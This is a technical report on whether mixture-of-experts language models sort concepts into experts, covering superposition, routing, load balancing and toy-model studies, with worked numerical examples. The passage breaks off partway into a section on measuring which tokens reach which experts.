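# Do Mixture-of-Experts Models Sort Concepts into Experts? The Evidence and What It Means for Interpretability

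## Features, neurons and experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that uses only a small part of itself to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). Like other language models, it passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters of every feed-forward layer. An MoE model replaces each of these layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers like this design because the model can store a great deal while the computation per token stays modest. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), a study of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reports that the model has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion (under 5 percent) are active for any one token.

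The word "expert" suggests a division of labour by subject, with biology in one expert and tax law in another. In a standard model, training determines what each expert does without anyone assigning subjects, and the resulting division may or may not follow the model's concepts. This report uses "partition claim" for the idea that each expert holds one coherent family of concepts and each family sits in one expert. If this claim is true, a researcher who wants to know how the model handles biology can study one small network and ignore the rest. Testing it requires some idea of what it means for a network to hold a concept.

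### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

At every point in the model each token has a vector, a list of numbers, which the layers read and update. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. (The transformer is the architecture behind nearly all current language models.) The stream starts as a vector that stands for the token itself. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which work on each token separately, then take turns adding to it:

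$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

At any depth, the stream is the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This is convenient for interpretability because a sum can be split into the contributions of its parts. Some recent models are slightly more complicated. DeepSeek-V4-Flash keeps four parallel streams and mixes them between layers, but in the design that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, each layer still takes in and returns a single vector of the usual width.

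A feed-forward layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the width of the stream:

$$h = \phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\,h$$

Each coordinate $h_j$ is a neuron. Row $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ is the pattern that makes the neuron fire, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the vector the neuron adds to the stream when it fires. Most current models use a variant, $h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x$, which multiplies two projections of the input elementwise, but a neuron is still one coordinate of $h$.

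Elhage and colleagues point out that a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers therefore contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as that the text is French, that the current word is a surname, or that a bracket is still open. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the hypothesis that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ The classic illustration is that the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen".

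The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Human-understandable concepts are the obvious candidates, but a model may well have learned useful properties that nobody has a word for. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and describes it as slightly circular. The looseness of the definition matters because most experiments test models against lists of concepts that people drew up.

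No axis of the residual stream is special. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted the matrices that read from and write to it to match, the model would behave identically. But the nonlinear function in a layer of neurons acts on each coordinate separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. Often they still don't, and superposition is the leading explanation.

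In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear faintly active too.

The toy experiment shows when that tradeoff is worthwhile. The researchers trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

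Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the two farther ones. A nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero removes the −0.81s, and a small threshold removes the 0.31s. This depends on features rarely firing together. If five features each fire independently on 10 percent of inputs, two or more fire together on about 8 percent of inputs. If each fires on 20 percent, that rises to 26 percent.

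If the pentagon is turned so that one feature points along the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate can be treated as a neuron. It moves by 1 for that feature, by 0.31 for two others and by −0.81 for the remaining two. Three unrelated features still activate it after negative values are set to zero. Such a neuron is polysemantic, and the inputs that activate it are a mix of unrelated concepts. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one concept. Real models contain both kinds, sometimes in the same layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network may keep monosemantic neurons for its most important or frequent features and compress the others. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the toy geometry carries over to large models.

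A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called latents. Researchers use SAEs to undo superposition, hoping that each latent will match one feature.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the sparse MoE layer in roughly its current form. The layer has $E$ experts, each a feed-forward network with neurons of its own, and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The router is a matrix $R$ with one row per expert. For an input $x$ the layer computes a score for every expert, keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ highest, turns those scores into gate weights and adds up the weighted outputs:

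$$s = Rx, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}} \ \text{ for } i \in T, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Experts outside $T$ have a gate weight of zero and don't run, which saves computation. The 2017 version also added random noise to the scores. Each row of $R$ is a direction in the same space as the features, and the score measures how far the token's vector points along that direction. Routing is therefore a very simple readout of whatever features are in the stream at that moment.

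This example has four experts with $k = 2$, a two-dimensional stream, and a token whose vector is $x = (2, 1)$. All the numbers are invented.

| Expert | Row of $R$ | Score $s_i$ | Gate weight $g_i$ | Output $E_i(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | never computed |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0 | never computed |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores. Their gate weights are $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 0.73$ and $e^1/(e^2+e^1) = 0.27$, so the layer's output is $0.73 \times (4,0) + 0.27 \times (0,2) = (2.92, 0.54)$. Adding this to the stream gives $(4.92, 1.54)$, the input to the next layer. If the following token has the vector $(-1, 2)$, its scores are −1, 2, 3 and −2.5, so it goes to experts 3 and 2. Expert 2 therefore processes both tokens, the first alongside expert 1 and the second alongside expert 3.

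Models differ in how they compute gate weights. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) converts all the scores to probabilities before discarding the low ones. In the example, this leaves the choice of experts unchanged but lowers the first token's gate weights to 0.64 and 0.24, so they no longer sum to 1.

The routing ratio $k/E$ is 0.5 in this example, which is higher than in practice. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) lists ratios of 0.25 for Mixtral-8x7B and about 0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, two openly available MoE models. A smaller ratio means sparser routing, which may reduce the pressure towards superposition inside each expert.

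### Load balancing and shared experts

A router that trains without any constraint tends to send everything to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the imbalance feeds itself: an expert that receives more tokens improves faster, so its scores rise and it receives more still. Developers therefore add load balancing, a training pressure that spreads tokens evenly. One common form is a penalty proportional to

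$$\sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives, scaled so that an even share equals 1, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. With even routing over four experts the sum is 1. If every token goes to the same two, and the router splits its probability equally between them, each has $f_i = 2$ and $P_i = 0.5$ and the sum is 2. Other models add an adjustable bias to each expert's score, a method that *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of that company's models, describes.

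Load balancing does not depend on meaning, and it limits how closely experts can match concepts. If 64 experts share the load evenly and each token is routed to 8 of them, every expert receives 12.5 percent of tokens. One expert therefore cannot take every token with a property that marks 30 percent of them, and an expert for a property that marks 0.1 percent must also take many unrelated tokens. Real balancing is only approximate, so these limits are not strict, but it always pushes experts toward equal shares of tokens, however common each concept is.

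The DeepSeekMoE design is meant to help experts specialise despite this. Dai and colleagues describe two obstacles to specialisation. Knowledge hybridity occurs when there are too few experts, so an expert has to store very different kinds of knowledge. Knowledge redundancy occurs when several experts learn the same common material. To reduce hybridity, they split the experts into smaller ones and activate more of them. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 out of 64 allows about 4.4 billion with the same amount of computation. To reduce redundancy, they add shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's choices, to store common knowledge.

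Not every developer considers shared experts necessary. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 experts per layer, runs 8 of them and has no shared expert. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), it balances load over the global batch and lets common abilities form among the routed experts. This difference matters for experiments that delete a routed expert, because a model with shared experts still runs them after the deletion.

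### Where the idea came from

The hope that experts will divide a problem into its natural parts is older than language models. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues tried to prevent the interference that occurs when one network learns several subtasks and progress on one disturbs the others. They used separate expert networks and a gating network that assigns each case to one or a few of them.

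Much of the paper is about the error function. Write $d$ for the correct output, $o_i$ for the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ for its weight. Earlier systems had minimised the error of the blend, $\lVert d - \sum_i p_i o_i \rVert^2$. Under that rule each expert learns to fix whatever error the others leave behind, so a change in one expert changes the target for all the rest, and many experts end up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues proposed $\sum_i p_i \lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$ instead, which requires each expert to get the whole answer right by itself. (Their simulations used a logarithmic variant that performed better.)

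"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested the system on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. The vowels form two overlapping pairs. Some experts learned to tell apart the vowels in one pair, and others learned to do so for the other pair. The mixtures reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size, and were equally accurate. In every run with 4 or 8 experts, only two or three remained in use.

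That partition is very clean, but it is weak evidence about current models. A modern MoE layer adds up the outputs of its selected experts, which is the blending that the 1991 paper argued against, although the top-$k$ rule limits how many experts contribute. Load balancing also prevents experts from going unused, which the vowel system allowed.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity, and distributed if each entity is a pattern over many elements and each element takes part in many entities. A system can combine the two, with separate modules for very different kinds of thing and a distributed code inside each module. The paper calls this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". An MoE model could look like that, with experts as the modules and polysemantic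 neurons inside them, or it could be distributed at both scales.

### Three claims in one

The partition claim therefore bundles together at least three claims, and an experiment usually tests only one of them.

The routing claim is that each expert receives one kind of token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses the term micro-domain for a fine-grained category of input, such as anatomy within medical text. Real text has far more micro-domains than any layer has experts, the paper notes, so several must share an expert. The routing claim holds if the micro-domains that share an expert are related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, and fails if they are unrelated, such as anatomy, chess openings and German verbs.

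The content claim is that each neuron inside an expert encodes one concept. The function claim is that each expert does one job, and that removing the expert removes only that job.

An expert could receive every token from cookery recipes and no others, so that the routing claim holds for it perfectly. If one of its neurons fires both for weights of flour and for names of fish, the content claim fails. If the model still writes good recipes after the expert is deleted, because other experts learned the same material from similar kinds of text, the function claim fails too. A different expert could receive both recipes and chess notation, while each of its neurons responds to only one thing, such as flour, fish or castling. The routing claim would then fail and the content claim would hold. A researcher who counted tokens and a researcher who probed neurons would correctly report opposite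 results about this second expert.

The claims about routing and function both depend on what makes two inputs alike. Inputs can be grouped by topic, if they are about the same subject, or by function, if they need the same processing. The word after "the patient was given" in a medical report and the word after "the defendant was given" in a court ruling belong to different topics, but the model may need to process both in much the same way. Conversely, spelling out "mitochondrion" from its fragments and recalling what a mitochondrion does are different operations within one topic.

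An expert that closed brackets in every kind of text would look mixed to someone who sorted its tokens by subject, but uniform to someone who sorted them by operation. Some of the long-running disagreement over whether experts specialise comes from this difference in sorting. An expert can also specialise in both ways. Herbst and colleagues describe one that closes brackets in LaTeX, which is a single operation in one narrow kind of document.

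## Theory and toy models of how experts divide features

An ordinary feed-forward layer computes every neuron for every token, whether or not the neuron fires. A neuron reserved for a feature that appears once in a million tokens would be idle almost all the time, so packing several rare features into one neuron saves computation. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, points out that experts reduce this advantage. An MoE layer doesn't have to run its German neurons on French text, so it can have many more neurons for the same computation, provided that the neurons it switches off fall into blocks. In the extreme case of a network that computed only the neurons that fire, splitting a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones would take no extra computation. Superposition makes use of the gap between how rarely features occur and how often neurons run, and in the paper's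 phrase "MoE eats that same gap". Elhage and colleagues therefore expected MoE models to have less superposition, but their toy networks had no experts.

### A toy model with experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added experts to the same kind of toy network. An input is a vector $x$ with one entry for each of $n$ features. Each entry is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1. Expert $e$ compresses the input into $m$ numbers with a matrix $W^e$ and tries to rebuild it with the same matrix:

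$$h^e = W^e x, \qquad \hat{x}^e = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top h^e + b^e\big), \qquad x' = \sum_{e \in T} w_e\,\hat{x}^e$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, $b^e$ is a vector of constants, $T$ is the set of $k$ experts that the router selects, and $w_e$ is an expert's gate weight. Column $i$ of $W^e$, written $W_i^e$, is the direction that expert $e$ uses for feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

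$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

To measure superposition, the researchers adapted a quantity from the earlier toy models called feature dimensionality, which is the fraction of a dimension that an expert gives to a feature:

$$D_i^e = \frac{\lVert W_i^e \rVert^2}{\sum_j \big(\hat{W}_i^e \cdot W_j^e\big)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i^e$ is $W_i^e$ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a feature that the expert ignores scores 0. Two features that share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions score ½ each. In the pentagon of the previous section, each feature scores $1/(1 + 2 \times 0.31^2 + 2 \times 0.81^2) = 0.4$, and the five scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the scores added up to roughly the total number of dimensions in both dense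 and MoE networks, so neither kind left much space unused.

They also counted features per dimension:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

The term $\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of an expert's feature directions. A direction has a length near 1 if the expert represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't, so the sum is roughly the number of features the expert represents. The weight $p_e$ reflects how much the network uses the expert. A value above 1 for the full expression indicates superposition, as in the pentagon, which has a value of 2.5.

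The main experiment used 100 equally important features and four networks with the same total size:

| Network | Experts | Dimensions per expert | Experts active | Dimensions in total | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | none | 20 | all of it | 20 | 20 |
| MoE | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| MoE | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| MoE | 20 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 5 |

The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the experts became smaller and more numerous. The MoE networks tended to stop at about one feature per dimension. This agrees with what Elhage and colleagues predicted.

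The dense network also reconstructed its inputs better at every level of sparsity. Its loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This result is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in the paper's abstract that sparse routing may make models more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". The MoE network also had less superposition partly because it stored fewer features. In a smaller experiment with 20 features and 6 dimensions in total, it represented 8 features, while the dense network represented 10.

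However, the dense network used 20 dimensions for each input while the MoE networks used 4 or 5, so it needed several times as much computation. When Chaudhari and colleagues matched networks by active size instead, in even smaller experiments, adding experts lowered the average loss. The gap of 0.03 to 0.08 therefore applies to replacing a dense network with an MoE of the same total size, whereas developers usually choose an MoE to get a larger model for the same computation.

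The cause of the trend among the three MoE networks is less clear. The abstract attributes the trend to the routing ratio $k/E$, but that ratio is 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25 in the three networks, which differ more in the number and size of their experts.

The measure itself is also ambiguous, because the paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the network uses expert $e$ and as the expert's average gate weight. These agree when $k = 1$, but for larger $k$ the probabilities add up to $k$ while the gate weights still add up to 1. Suppose each of the 20 one-dimensional experts holds exactly one feature. The measure should then be 1, which is what probabilities give, but gate weights give 0.2 because the formula divides by $k = 5$ once too often. Since $k$ rises from 1 to 2 to 5 across the three networks, the gate-weight version would fall along the series regardless of what the experts had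 learned. The comparison between the dense network and the four-expert network, where $k = 1$, doesn't have this problem, so it is more reliable.

### How much follows from routing alone

Chaudhari and colleagues report that features in different experts have zero interference, whereas in a dense network any feature can interfere with any other. With $k = 1$ this is true by construction, because only one expert runs and nothing stored in the others can affect the output. It would be true even if the experts had random weights. Training can change only the interference within each expert, and some trained experts did have superposition.

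The isolation is weaker in a language model. Several experts usually run at once and add their outputs to the same residual stream, where vectors from different experts can overlap. Routing is also easier in the toy model because its router receives the original input, where each feature has its own axis, while a language model's router receives a stream in which the features already overlap.

Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature "monosemantic" when it has little superposition, and they say explicitly that they don't mean it aligns with a neuron. For example, two features in a two-dimensional expert could be at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes. They wouldn't interfere, and each would have a dimensionality of 1, but both neurons would respond to both features, so someone who probed the neurons would call them polysemantic. The experiment therefore supports a claim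 about how crowded experts are, not the claim that each neuron encodes one concept.

An MoE can in principle avoid superposition entirely. If no input has more than $m$ features, a designer can build one expert for every possible set of $m$ features and give each feature in the set its own dimension. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this construction, and a linear router can select the right expert by adding up the strengths of the features in each set and choosing the largest total. But with 100 features and 5 dimensions per expert, the layer needs about 75 million experts, so in any realistic layer, experts must handle many different combinations of features.

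### Blurred boundaries and the effect of the starting point

In the original toy networks, a small change in a feature's rarity or importance could abruptly change how the network stored it. The network would switch from ignoring the feature to storing it in superposition, or to giving it its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change.

Chaudhari and colleagues looked for the same boundaries in networks with two features in one dimension, three in one dimension and three in two. The networks had one active expert and at most as many experts as features. For each combination of sparsity and importance, they trained ten networks and kept the best. Networks with a single expert had sharp boundaries. With more experts, most of the boundaries disappeared, and one expert specialised in the most important feature. At sparsities between roughly 0.48 and 0.7, neighbouring settings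 led to quite different solutions in several of the networks.

This is weak evidence that experts follow a different strategy from dense networks. Each expert had as many dimensions as the whole dense network, so adding experts increased the total number of dimensions. For example, two one-dimensional experts can represent two features without superposition. Training noise may also explain part of the patchwork, since the paper attributes uneven losses across neighbouring settings to the relative instability of MoE training.

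The experiments on specialisation are more informative about how features are divided among experts. Chaudhari and colleagues say that an expert "occupies" a feature if the router sends it inputs in which only that feature is active. They call the expert specialised if it also represents the feature with relatively little superposition. With $k = 1$, the inputs sent to each expert form a convex cone. Multiplying an input by a positive number therefore doesn't change which expert receives it, and any mixture of two inputs sent to the same expert also goes to that expert. With larger $k$, each expert's region is a union of convex cones, so a mixture of two inputs sent to an expert may not go to that expert.

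The researchers then set the router's initial weights by hand in a network with 20 features and four experts of five dimensions each. When they assigned one feature to each expert, that was the only feature the expert learned to represent cleanly, meaning without superposition. When they assigned the five most important features to one expert, it represented four of them cleanly, and the experts with less important features represented none cleanly. When they shuffled the features among experts, each expert cleanly represented only the most important one or more of its assigned features. When all features were equally important, every expert represented all of them in superposition, though its assigned features still overlapped less with other features than average.

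The stated setting for these runs is $S = 0.1$, so each feature is present in 90 percent of inputs. When features are this common, even a dense toy network gives its most important features their own dimensions, so the clean features are not surprising. The runs do show that the router's starting point strongly determines which expert gets which feature.

A larger test used 100 networks for each way of initialising the router, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. With a standard random start, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no clean feature, 387 had one, and 152 had two or more. With a hand-assigned start, 335 had none. The ten-dimensional experts averaged 0.7 clean features after a random start and 1.0 after an assigned start, so most of what they held was still in superposition. An expert with one clean feature received about 10 percent of all inputs. It received 18 percent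 of the inputs containing that feature after a random start and 24 percent after an assigned start, so other experts processed most of them.

The features in these experiments also have no meanings, and each is equally likely to appear with any other. So while the toy networks can show that experts divide features among themselves, they can't show whether related features would end up in the same expert.

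### Why an expert might collect unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues give reasons to expect related features to end up in different experts. They contrast the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, in which related micro-domains share an expert, with the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, in which unrelated micro-domains share one. The two differ only if a layer has fewer experts than micro-domains, since otherwise each micro-domain can have its own expert.

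That is the normal case. Suppose there are 1,000 micro-domains and a layer has 64 experts. Even if each micro-domain uses only one expert, some expert must serve at least 16 of them. If each always uses the same eight experts, the average expert serves 125. Micro-domains therefore have to share experts, but the count doesn't determine which ones share. The 64 experts could still correspond to 64 broad subjects.

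Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks tend to store features at right angles to each other when those features often occur together, because interference between them would otherwise cause frequent errors. Features that seldom occur together can overlap with few errors. Lasy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to experts. Flour and butter appear in the same sentences, so an expert that handles both has to keep them apart. Flour and castling almost never appear together, so they can use the same neurons. By this reasoning, an expert that collects unrelated micro-domains can fit more features into the same space and apply a different operation depending on which domain is present.

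Lasy and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the toy result of Chaudhari and colleagues. An expert's weights may represent each of its assigned features cleanly even though the features are unrelated.

But the interference argument doesn't account for routing. In a dense layer, all the neurons run on every token, so it doesn't matter how they are grouped. In an MoE layer, a token can only use features in the experts it is routed to. If the features for flour and butter are in separate experts, a sentence about pastry needs both experts.

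### A worked example

Suppose a layer has to pass on the strengths of four features. A1 and A2 always appear together, as do B1 and B2, and no token has both A and B features. When a pair appears, its two strengths are independent numbers between 0 and 1. The layer has two experts, each holding two features, and adds their outputs. The features can be grouped by topic, with the A features in expert 1 and the B features in expert 2, or mixed, with A1 and B1 in expert 1 and A2 and B2 in expert 2.

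Suppose a token has A1 = 0.8 and A2 = 0.3, $k = 1$, and each expert has two dimensions, enough for both its features. The router scores each expert by adding up the strengths of the features it holds. If features are grouped by topic, expert 1 holds both A1 and A2. It scores 1.1 and expert 2 scores 0, so the token goes to expert 1, which recovers both strengths. If the grouping is mixed, A1 is in expert 1 and A2 is in expert 2, and the scores are 0.8 and 0.3. The token again goes to expert 1, which recovers A1 but has no information about A2, so grouping by topic works better in this example.

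Now let $k = 2$, and let each expert have a single dimension. In the mixed layer, expert 1 stores A1 as a positive number and B1 as a negative one, so when it computes 0.8, A1 must have strength 0.8. Expert 2 recovers A2's strength of 0.3 in the same way, and nothing is lost. In the layer grouped by topic, expert 1 has to fit both A1 and A2 into one number. If it stores them with opposite signs, it computes $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and gets both wrong. Ignoring A2 would be better, but the layer would still lose one feature, while expert 2 would have no active features to represent.

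This table gives the number of features, out of the two present, that each arrangement can recover exactly:

| Dimensions per expert | Grouping | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | By topic | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Mixed | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | By topic | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Mixed | 1 | 2 |

Grouping by topic helps when a token can visit few experts and each has room for everything the token needs. Mixing helps when experts are cramped and a token can visit several. (With only two experts, $k = 2$ means that the layer is no longer sparse, but the same conflict arises in a larger layer if the router can send each A token to both experts that hold A features.)

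If we drop the rule that each expert holds two features, a better arrangement is possible. A two-dimensional expert can hold all four, with A1 opposite B1 on one axis and A2 opposite B2 on the other. It recovers any token completely, even with $k = 1$. The expert keeps features that occur together and represents an unrelated group in the same two dimensions. This is close to what Lasy and colleagues propose, since their hypothesis concerns whole micro-domains, each a group of related features, sharing an expert.

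The example counts dimensions, but the content claim is about neurons. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) gives a theorem on when the best code assigns each variable its own neurons, in a setting that penalises neural activity. One might expect this to happen when the variables are statistically independent. The theorem depends instead on the range of combinations that can occur. It is enough that, for every pair of variables $s_j$ and $s_{j'}$, the first can still reach its minimum when the second is at either extreme:

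$$\min\big[\,s_j \mid s_{j'} \text{ is at its maximum or minimum}\,\big] = \min s_j$$

Flour and butter can be strongly correlated and still satisfy this condition if each is sometimes absent when the other is at full strength. So features that usually occur together don't have to share neurons.

The theory has no router, and a router can change which combinations of feature values an expert receives. Suppose two features vary freely between 0 and 1, and expert 1 receives only the tokens in which the first is stronger. In those tokens, the second feature can approach 1 only if the first does too, so expert 1 never receives a token with the first absent and the second at full strength. Without that combination, the theorem no longer guarantees separate neurons. Routing could therefore make neurons less specific in some experts, even though it reduces the number of features each expert has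 to represent.

### What a linear router can tell apart

All these arrangements assume a router that can carry them out. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove two propositions about what routers do, and the first limits how differently a router can treat similar tokens. Let $h_i$ and $h_j$ be the vectors of two tokens as they reach the router $R$. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the main directions of the data, which keeps the part of a vector along those directions and discards the rest. Then

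$$\lVert Rh_i - Rh_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert R\Pi \rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_i - h_j) \rVert \;+\; \lVert R(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j) \rVert$$

The left side is the difference between the tokens' scores. On the right, $\lVert R\Pi \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference along the main directions, and the last term accounts for the part of the difference outside them. The proof splits $h_i - h_j$ into those two parts and applies the triangle inequality. If most of the variation lies in the main directions, the last term is small, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores.

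The four-expert router from the previous section gives the token (2, 1) scores of 2, 1, −1 and 0, so the token goes to experts 1 and 2. A nearby token, (2.1, 0.9), scores 2.1, 0.9, −1.2 and 0.15, and goes to the same two experts. But tokens with similar scores can go to different experts. The token (2, 0.51) goes to experts 1 and 2, whose scores are 2 and 0.51, with expert 4 just behind at 0.49. For (2, 0.49), the scores of experts 2 and 4 swap, and expert 4 replaces expert 2.

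Near ties like this may be common further down the ranking. When Wang and colleagues kept only the top 1,200 of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 percent of tokens, so the dropped directions often affect which expert ranks sixth.

According to the paper's abstract, similarity between token vectors is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity in expert usage. The proposition supports "sufficient", except for near ties. It doesn't support "necessary", which would require tokens that use the same experts to have similar vectors. Suppose the stream in the example had a third dimension where every row of the router is zero. The tokens (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) would be far apart but get identical scores.

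An ordinary router can give identical scores to tokens with different vectors. A router for 64 experts has 64 rows, so if the residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, a token's vector can move along at least 1,984 independent directions without changing any score. The body of the paper also says that tokens with different vectors may get either similar or different scores.

The bound is compatible with the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis because it applies in only one direction. Two anatomy tokens with nearly identical vectors will tend to go to the same expert, but a distant group of chess tokens may go there too. The bound also only weakly constrains whether anatomy and surgery will share an expert, because a router with a large $\lVert R\Pi \rVert$ can separate groups that are fairly close.

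Wang and colleagues conclude that specialisation is a property of the model's representations and not of the routing architecture. The inequality holds for any linear map, even an untrained one, so it can't establish this conclusion by itself. Training adjusts the representations and the router together, and each may shape the other.

### What load balancing makes the router ignore

Load balancing is another reason to expect each expert to handle a mix of subjects. Lasy and colleagues note that a document is mostly about one broad subject, so a small batch of training text covers few subjects. The balancing penalty still pushes the router to spread that batch over all the experts.

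Suppose a model has two experts, $k = 1$, and a confident router that sends recipes to expert 1 and chess to expert 2. On a batch that is half recipes and half chess, the penalty $\sum f_i P_i$ from the previous section is 1, the value for perfect balance. On a batch of only recipes it is 2, and the router can lower it only by sending some recipes to the chess expert. Very large batches don't entirely remove this problem, because the penalty still pushes the router to split any subject that makes up more than one expert's share of tokens.

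How far this applies to a given model depends on how its developers compute the penalty. Lasy and colleagues mention that OLMoE, an openly available MoE model, trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which must cover many subjects. But developers may calculate the balance over smaller pieces of a batch, in which case the size of those pieces is what matters.

The second proposition of Wang and colleagues puts the argument in mathematical form. They write each token's vector as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is a direction that all the tokens share and the $\xi_i$ are individual differences that average to zero. They use a simplified penalty, the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and an even split over $E$ experts. If the scores are small, the probability of expert $e$ is approximately

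$$\frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{E}\big(s_e - \bar{s}\big)$$

where $s_e$ is its score and $\bar{s}$ is the average score over all experts. When we average this over the tokens, the individual differences cancel and only the scores that come from $\mu$ remain. The split is even only if $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score.

With two experts, suppose $\mu$ adds 0.4 to expert 1's score and nothing to expert 2's. The average probabilities are then about 0.6 and 0.4. If training changes the router so that $\mu$ adds 0.2 to both, the probabilities become equal. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the gate weights nor the choice of experts, so $\mu$ no longer affects routing.

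How much harm this does depends on what the tokens in a batch share. Over a large and varied batch, $\mu$ is whatever all text has in common, and ignoring it is harmless. Over a batch of medical articles, $\mu$ includes the fact that the text is medical, and the penalty pushes the router to ignore that too. The router can still send anatomy and surgery to different experts, since they differ in $\xi_i$, but it is less likely to keep medical text together. Wang and colleagues add that the shared direction changes from one small batch to the next, which may prevent the router from settling on informative directions. They suggest this may explain an earlier finding that models balanced over small batches lose their specialisation by topic.

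The proposition assumes that the router's scores are small and that it trains only to balance its load. In practice the load-balancing penalty is a small term added to the main objective, so the router should weaken shared directions without eliminating them. The result also doesn't apply to models that balance load by adjusting a bias for each expert. In the example, a bias of −0.4 on expert 1 would cancel the effect of $\mu$ without changing the router's matrix. Wang and colleagues found signs of suppression in models trained with a penalty but not in two models trained without one. Those two also used a different optimiser, so the penalty may not explain the difference.

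## Which tokens are sent to which experts

Researchers test the routing claim by running labelled text through a model and recording which experts the router selects for each token. The label may be a subject, a language or a task. Most studies report the share of a label's tokens that reach a given expert, which can differ greatly from the share of that expert's tokens that carry the label.

Suppose medical text makes up 2 percent of all tokens, and an expert receives 12.5 percent of all tokens but 60 percent of the medical ones. The expert clearly prefers medicine, since it receives medical tokens at nearly five times its usual rate. But the medical share of its tokens is only

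$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.60}{0.125} = 0.096$$

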